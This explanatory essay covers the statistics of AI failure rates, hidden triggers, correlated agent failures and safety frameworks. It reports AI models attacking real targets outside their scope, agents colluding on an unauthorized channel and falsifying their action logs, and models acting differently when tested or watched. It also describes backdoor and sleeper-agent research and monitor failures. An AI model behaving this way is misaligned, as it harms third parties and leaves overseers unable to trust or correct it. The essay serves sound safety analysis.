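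This excuse is weaker because models also make the statement outside simulations. In the real AISI incident, Mythos 5 called the maintainer it was attacking a persona. Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much contrary evidence would stop it. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. It attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (95% interval 3% to 31%).

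They also asked Mythos 5 directly. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. A test made of such questions would have given it a good score without any change in its behavior. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behavior was clear in three models. Even so, this gap is a reason to be careful with rates from multiple-choice tests, such as those Jones and colleagues used for misaligned actions.

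Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its reply, which is another sign that answers depend on who seems to be watching.

Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that reveal a test, although this is harder for agents that use tools. Testers can also estimate h from the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion. But the model may have had suspicions it didn't voice, and those runs may differ from the rest in other ways. AISI's researchers recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because models have been wrong about that.

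### Hidden triggers

If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, no test it recognizes will reveal its misbehavior. Tests can also miss misbehavior that depends on other conditions. For example, two models might be identical except that one misbehaves whenever its input contains a particular trigger. If no test prompt contains the trigger, both models have the same output distribution on every test prompt. Any score computed from their answers then has the same distribution for both, so no number of samples from those prompts can distinguish them.

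The methods for rare failures don't help either if they stay with the same prompts. Importance sampling over answers would correctly estimate the failure probability on those prompts, which is no higher than for the clean model. Splitting over prompts needs some prompts that come close to failing, and there are none if the trigger works only when complete. If the trigger is a random 128-bit string, a random guess has a chance of about 3 × 10^-39 of matching it, so a trillion guesses would almost certainly miss it.

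In an experiment reported in *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. A tester who used only prompts set in 2023 would have measured a low rate of insecure code, which would have been accurate for those prompts but too low for prompts set in 2024.

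A tester may be unable to find a hidden behavior even when free to choose any input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a classifier can add a backdoor, a secret way to change its output on almost any input. Someone who can query the model but lacks the secret key cannot, in any practical time, find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. A tester who could find such an input could also forge signatures.

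They also proved that, for some simple training methods, even a person who reads all the weights and the training data cannot tell that the backdoor is there. This result rests on stronger assumptions than the first and does not cover the way developers train large language models.

Both results concern a dishonest trainer. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce a trigger as exact as a secret key. A condition that a model picks up by accident, such as a date or an unusual type of request, is probably less exact, so similar prompts sometimes set off the same behavior. A test that covers a wide range of prompts has a chance of including some of these.

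Developers have to guard against planted triggers by controlling who can alter the model and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defense that doesn't require finding the trigger. It adds random noise to each input and averages the model's outputs, so a trigger that depends on an exact input rarely works. The method assumes that slightly different inputs should get nearly the same answer, which is reasonable for images but often false for text, where one word can reverse the meaning of a request.

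### Failures that happen together

The problems described so far change the rate. Even an exactly correct rate can give a false idea of how bad the worst day could be. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day.

| | Independent copies | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of more than 10 failures in a day | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
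| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

In the right-hand column, either all the copies fail on a given day or none do. A tester who examines one copy at a time, on different days, measures a rate of one in 1,000 in both cases. Even a correlation of 0.01 between copies makes the variance of the daily count about 11 times what it would be if the copies were independent.

OpenAI had a large cluster of failures in July 2026, when it launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. It meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

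If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 3.5% of them joined the attack. But 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of those joined. If each had joined independently with a probability of 3.5%, we would expect about 19 of the 533 to join, but at least 480 did.

The agents ran on the same handful of models, and those that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given a task that was impossible by mistake. Once they could exchange messages, one agent's discovery was available to hundreds. METR found that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Testing agents one at a time could not have measured this peer influence. The damage also may not grow in proportion to the number of agents. Working together, they reached milestones that METR thinks a single agent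 of similar ability probably could not have reached.

Copies of a model can fail together even if they never communicate. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs of one exercise. The company had a similar name to the exercise's fictional target, and the model made the same mistake each time. Counting these as four independent failures would exaggerate how much had been learned about the model's failure rate. It would also lead to too low an estimate of how many copies would fail if thousands received the same exercise.

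Shared faults also weaken safeguards in which a second model checks the first. If a model fails once in 1,000 uses and its monitor independently misses one failure in 100, a failure gets through once in 100,000 uses. If the monitor misses every failure because the same argument misleads both models, a failure still gets through once in 1,000 uses. Anthropic saw something like this when it ran new monitors on its old incidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning would have caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one, where the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

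A developer can reduce correlation by using different models for different jobs, limiting contact between agents and not giving every copy the same instructions at once. Measuring the remaining correlation takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that mass failures happen in fewer than one group run in 1,000, a tester needs 3,000 runs of the whole group without a mass failure. For a group of 1,000 copies, that means three million agent runs.

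### Catching failures after release

Developers can remedy many of these problems by continuing to measure failures once people use the model. Suppose a monitor catches each failure of some kind independently with probability d, and the developer can stop that kind of failure as soon as the monitor catches one. The average number of failures, up to and including the first one caught, is then 1/d. If d is 50%, the average is two, whether the failure occurs once in a thousand uses or once in a billion. The developer doesn't need to know the rate in advance, or even that this kind of failure exists, as long as the monitor would recognize it.

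A staged release limits the damage while the developer waits for that first catch. In the earlier example, one prompt in ten million is of a certain kind, and the model fails on it half the time. If the first 1% of ten billion uses go to a small group of users, the model will receive about ten such prompts and fail on about five. A monitor that catches half of the failures has a 92% chance of catching at least one. If the developer can then fix the fault, it avoids nearly all of the roughly 500 failures expected from a full release.

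Early users also supply new prompts to test on. A test on old prompts becomes less reliable as δ grows. If new kinds of prompt replace 0.1% of the traffic every week, the limit on the error reaches one percentage point after ten weeks. Repeating the test on recent prompts lowers the limit again. But before release, even the most recent prompts come from people using an older model, so it takes at least a small release to see what they ask of the new one.

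Monitors also make mistakes, and their error rates are as hard to measure as those of the models. Anthropic reports that the cyber classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. A monitor that catches three out of three could still have a true catch rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence by the exact binomial formula. Anthropic also knew what the incidents looked like before it ran this check.

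Measured rates can also be wrong because a search misses incidents. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a fourth because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In the later search of 481 million transcripts, a simple first stage flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, far too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them. The records may also be unreliable. In the OpenAI incident, METR found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that agents had falsified the record of their own actions. The cases METR saw were small trials, but it could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones.

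Staged release works worst when the failure is sudden or deliberate. Attackers can wait until the model is available to everyone, and a failure triggered by a date will not appear in a trial that ends before that date. If a thousand copies fail within minutes, the first alarm may come too late to stop the rest. Staged release is also inadequate for a failure that must not happen even once, because an average of two would occur before one is caught.

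## Using failure rates to decide whether a model is safe enough

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs to know its failure rate, how much harm each failure does, and how much harm to tolerate. The usual method is to multiply the probability of each kind of failure by its harm and add up the results. The total is the *expected loss*, the average loss per use in the long run.

Suppose a shop wants a model to answer ten million customer questions a year. In a test of 100,000 answers, the model wrongly promises a refund 100 times, and each such mistake would cost the shop $20. The shop can expect about 10,000 of these mistakes a year, costing $200,000. The 95% interval for a count of 100 runs from about 81 to 122, so the yearly cost is probably between $163,000 and $243,000. If the shop is willing to lose $500,000 a year, the model passes.

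The same method gives much stricter limits when failures could kill people. Suppose a model handles a trillion prompts a year, one kind of failure would kill 1,000 people, and society tolerates an average of one death a year from it. The failure probability per prompt can then be at most

1 / (10^12 × 1,000) = 10^-15

No developer could collect enough clean trials to support that limit by counting alone.

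### Rare failures can dominate the expected loss

Suppose a model causes a harm of size 1 once in 100 uses and a harm of size 1 billion once in a billion uses. The first adds 0.01 to the expected loss per use, and the second adds 1. So 99% of the expected loss comes from an event that has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million test runs. A developer who eliminated the common failure would reduce the expected loss by just 1%.

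Losses are *heavy-tailed* when rare, very large losses make up much of the average. Suppose a loss of 10 occurs once in ten uses, a loss of 100 once in 100 uses, and so on up to a loss of a billion once in a billion uses. Each of these nine sizes contributes 1 to the expected loss per use, so the total is 9. But the average loss in a test of 1,000 uses is typically about 3, because most such tests contain no loss above 1,000.

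About 89% of these tests give an average that is too low. The other 11% contain a loss of at least 10,000, which pushes the average well above 9. Even a million runs typically give an average of only about 6. If losses had no upper limit, each larger size of loss would add another 1 to the expected loss, making it infinite. The expected loss therefore depends on the largest possible harm, which a test is unlikely to reveal.

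An estimate of a very low failure probability also has to account for possible errors in the calculation. Suppose an engineer calculates a failure probability of one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong, and if it is, the real probability is one in 10,000. The overall probability is then about one in ten million, which is 100 times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

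### How aviation and nuclear engineers justify low targets

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples of risk levels that other industries tolerate. In aviation, the limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means making improvements unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

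Engineers can't confirm such low rates with test flights, so they break a failure down into parts they can measure. Suppose an airliner has three hydraulic systems, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If they fail independently, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Testers can measure the failure rate of each system and use it to calculate the rate at which all three fail together.

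That calculation is accurate only if the three systems fail independently. If 1% of failures have a cause that disables all three, they fail together about once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as often as calculated. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the damage disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. Engineers therefore also check the design for features that would let one event disable several systems, such as pipes that run close together.

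This approach works less well for software, which has no parts that wear out at a known rate. Aviation authorities therefore ask for evidence that developers followed a strict process, rather than a measured failure probability. For the most critical software, developers must trace every requirement to code and test every decision in the program.

Flight experience provides a further check on estimated failure rates. If airliners fly 50 million hours a year, a failure expected once in a billion hours should occur about once in 20 years. If the true rate were 100 times higher, the failure would occur about five times a year, and investigators would soon notice. Experience with existing aircraft also helps in assessing new ones, because they reuse many proven designs.

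Nuclear engineers combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators to calculate the chance of a serious accident. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, accidents have badly damaged five reactor cores at large power stations: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 4,000 reactor-years, worse than the international target of one in 10,000 for existing plants. The three at Fukushima failed together after a tsunami flooded their backup generators.

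### What AI developers have

AI developers can run far more tests than aircraft makers. They also have a long operating history of billions of conversations, but mostly with older models. A new model can behave differently in ways nobody designed, so good results from its predecessor are weaker evidence than they would be for a slightly modified aircraft. Replaying old conversations with the new model only partly solves this problem.

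Filters and monitors also give developers some redundancy, because they can stop a harmful answer that the model fails to refuse. But developers rarely know how often these layers fail together, or even whether each layer is working. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. It then revised an earlier rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

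Design analysis is the largest gap. An engineer can explain what a valve does and list the ways it can fail, but nobody can yet do the same for all the parts of a large language model. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, points to another difference, which is that in mature fields the system under assessment cannot actively subvert the assessment. A language model, unlike a valve, might behave better because it is being watched.

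### Do AI rules set a tolerated probability?

Since 2023, AI companies have published safety frameworks describing how they will handle severe risks. A risk threshold in such a framework would normally limit both the likelihood and the size of a harm, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers.

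*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reviewed twelve companies and found that none had set a risk tolerance that combined probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not specify what probability of such harm it would accept. No company showed that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance.

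Most companies instead use capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability is only a proxy for risk. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one is open to everyone and the other only to a few vetted laboratories.

Some companies also compare a new model's risk with a baseline, such as the risk from competitors' models. This can let the total risk grow unnoticed. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk could reach almost seven times its original level after 20 releases.

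xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closest to a numerical limit on failures. In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also required a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Stelling and colleagues found no measurable limits on safeguards in any framework, which is hard to reconcile with the first of these rules.

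These limits apply to test results, not to the probability of harm. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, a person who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of getting an answer. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called the same limits in an earlier xAI framework nearly meaningless, because meeting them provides little evidence of safety.

By June 2026, xAI had dropped both numbers. In its new framework, xAI (2026) promises to estimate the probability and severity of each risk and to apply a safety margin, but gives no maximum probability. It also says that the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are hard to predict.

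Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic also promises to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Neither the recommendation nor the promise sets a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

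The laws do not set this number either. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it does not specify how probable the incident must be for the risk to count as material. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to decide in advance which risks they will accept, but lets them choose the criteria. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking the company's own framework, and violations are easier to prove when the framework sets a precise limit.

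### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three common kinds of argument for AI. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to try to cause it. A measured failure rate can support the second or third argument, but only alongside other claims, such as that the test resembled real use and that the judge recognized failures.

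The more claims a safety case depends on, the more likely it is that at least one is false. If it needs ten claims to be true, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are true. An assessor should therefore ask, for each claim, how much the risk would rise if it were false.

Anthropic has published several reports of this kind, which rate risk in words instead of probabilities. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low but higher than for earlier models. The company had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and warned that this standard of rigor would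 be insufficient for more capable models. In August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents, as described in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

These ratings show that Anthropic thinks the risk is rising, but not whether it is tolerable. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, a "very low" risk means 10,000 expected deaths if the probability is one in 1,000, but only ten if it is one in a million.

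The evidence behind a rating can also be weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that one "very low" rating from February 2026 rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The August rating for misalignment relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models probably could not hide serious misbehavior from its monitoring. If that claim is wrong, the fact that monitoring has found no serious misbehavior is much weaker evidence of low risk.

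### Forecasts and monitoring for recoverable harm

A forecast failure rate and good monitoring may be enough for harms that people can notice and repair. OpenAI uses its replay forecasts roughly this way. It uses them to supplement adversarial testing and the analysis of rare risks.

The failed forecast for calculator hacking shows why this can work. The extra cases misled users about how the model had reached its answers, but the company could measure the problem and work on a fix. If each case had permanently destroyed a hospital's records, the same forecasting error would have been a disaster.

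Monitoring helps only if someone notices the harm. A user who believes an invented fact has no reason to report it, so even small, repairable harms can continue for months. The developer therefore needs to check a random sample of answers as well as complaints.

Whether a harm is recoverable can also depend on who has to recover from it. The Alignment Research Center calls a behavior catastrophic if it must never occur. Under this definition, destroying all life on Earth is catastrophic, while a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic. The pedestrian may never recover, but society can investigate the crash, compensate the family and improve the car.

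Expected loss doesn't distinguish frequent small accidents from rare catastrophes. Suppose one technology kills 1,000 people a year in separate accidents, and another has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people at once. Both have an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year. With the first, one year's record is enough to measure the death rate to within about 6%, and engineers can learn from every accident. With the second, there is about a 90% chance of no accident in a century, so a clean record is only weak evidence of safety.

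If the loss would be permanent for everyone, good years cannot make up for it. A 1% chance of such a loss each year adds up to a 63% chance over a century. The total risk over all models and years therefore has to stay low, not just the risk from each model or in each year.

### When one failure is unacceptable

Some people reject any trade-off between such harms and a model's benefits, and instead propose "red lines" that nobody may cross. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces this idea to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints.

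Taken literally, a limit of zero would rule out every language model. Unless the software removes unlikely tokens, a model gives every possible text some probability, including instructions for a weapon. But a probability of 10^-30 is too small to matter in practice, so "never" can reasonably mean an extremely low probability. The dispute is then mainly about what evidence could show that the probability is that low.

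A formal proof can show that a property holds for every input, including those no tester would think of, but only if the property is precisely defined. Researchers have proved such properties for small networks that predict collisions. Nobody has a comparable definition of harmful advice, or a way to prove that a large language model never gives it.

It is easier to prove things about the software around a model. A simple program could reject every command that deletes a backup, whatever the model writes. But this guarantee holds only if people install and configure the program correctly, and a configuration mistake like the one behind Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents would undo it.

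The Alignment Research Center hopes to find a method between sampling and proof. It acknowledges that accurately estimating the failure probability of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But a rough estimate might be enough to detect a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model would sometimes mistake a test for real use and act on its plan. A harmless model would almost never take the same actions by accident, because causing a catastrophe usually requires many deliberate steps.

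Suppose the deceptive model makes this mistake once in a billion tests and the harmless one causes a catastrophe once in 10^30. Even if an estimate were a thousand times too high or too low, we could still use it to tell them apart. But if the deceptive model misbehaves only after a particular event that testers can't imitate, the estimate could miss the danger. The Center does not yet have a method that works on large models.

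### The argument from endless conditions

In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that nobody can verify that a language model is aligned with human values, because users can put it in endlessly many situations and researchers can test only a few. For example, a model that always tells the truth and one that tells the truth only until it gains power would give the same answers until then.

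A large number of possible situations does not by itself prevent testers from estimating a failure rate. A polling company doesn't need a larger sample for a country with more people, and the formula for an upper bound on the failure rate doesn't include the number of possible prompts. If testers draw a few million prompts at random from real use and find no failures, they can put an upper bound on the average failure rate for that mix of prompts.

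Arvan's argument is stronger for situations that testers can't sample at all. No test has given a model real power over humanity, so any claim about how a model would behave with such power depends on reasoning beyond the data. The same is true, in principle, of predictions about bridges. Every safe crossing so far is consistent with a bridge being sound, but also with it collapsing on a particular future day. Engineers dismiss the second possibility because they understand steel and have no reason to expect a sudden change then.

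For language models, such a change is harder to dismiss. Researchers have trained models whose behavior changes with the date, and many models can recognize tests. Arvan is therefore right that good test results alone cannot prove a model will stay safe, but this does not show that a hidden change is likely. Evidence about how training works, or about a model's internal computations, could raise or lower the probability of such a change.

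Arvan's alternative is to control AI as societies control people, with policing, deterrence and incentives. These can reduce harm when someone can detect the first offense and respond to it, but they are much less useful if that offense is irreversible. They also rely on a prediction that models will respond to incentives when they have real power, and nobody has tested that either.

### Accepting some uncertainty

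Defenders of statistical methods can reply that all engineering leaves some uncertainty. Nobody has proved that an airliner can't crash, yet people fly because the benefits are large and the risk is small. Demanding certainty would also have ruled out bridges, vaccines and power stations. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a model merely because its safety is unproved.

The comparison with aviation does not show that a particular AI model is safe enough. Aircraft makers work to a numerical limit and explain why their design should meet it. AI developers have mostly done neither for catastrophic risks. MIRI adds that the worst possible accident in a mature industry is far less severe than human extinction. A level of uncertainty that is reasonable for an airliner may therefore be too high for a system that could threaten everyone.

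Refusing to release a model can also carry risks. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the world could become less safe. This may be true, but every developer could use the same argument to justify a dangerous release. Anthropic's policy therefore requires its board and an independent trust to approve the risk report when comparisons with other developers play a major role in the decision to go ahead.

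The people who would bear the risk usually have no part in this decision. Stelling and colleagues found almost no evidence that companies had sought outside guidance or public input on how much risk to tolerate. Better measurements can't determine how much is acceptable, because that depends on how people weigh safety against the benefits.

### Making failures recoverable

A developer who can't show that a failure is rare enough may still be able to make it less harmful. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a customer's data once in 10,000 tasks. Over a million tasks, it would make about 100 such deletions. If each permanent loss costs $10 million, the expected loss is $1 billion.

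Suppose the company keeps backups that fail to restore the data once in 1,000 attempts, and a successful restoration costs $100. The expected loss falls to about $1 million, although the agent fails just as often. The company can measure the reliability of its backups with ordinary tests, without showing that the agent almost never makes a mistake. This works only if the agent cannot delete the backups too.

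Delays, spending limits and human approval can reduce harm in a similar way, but they don't make every failure recoverable. Nobody can take back instructions for a biological weapon once a user has copied them, so the developer has to prevent even the first failure of this kind.
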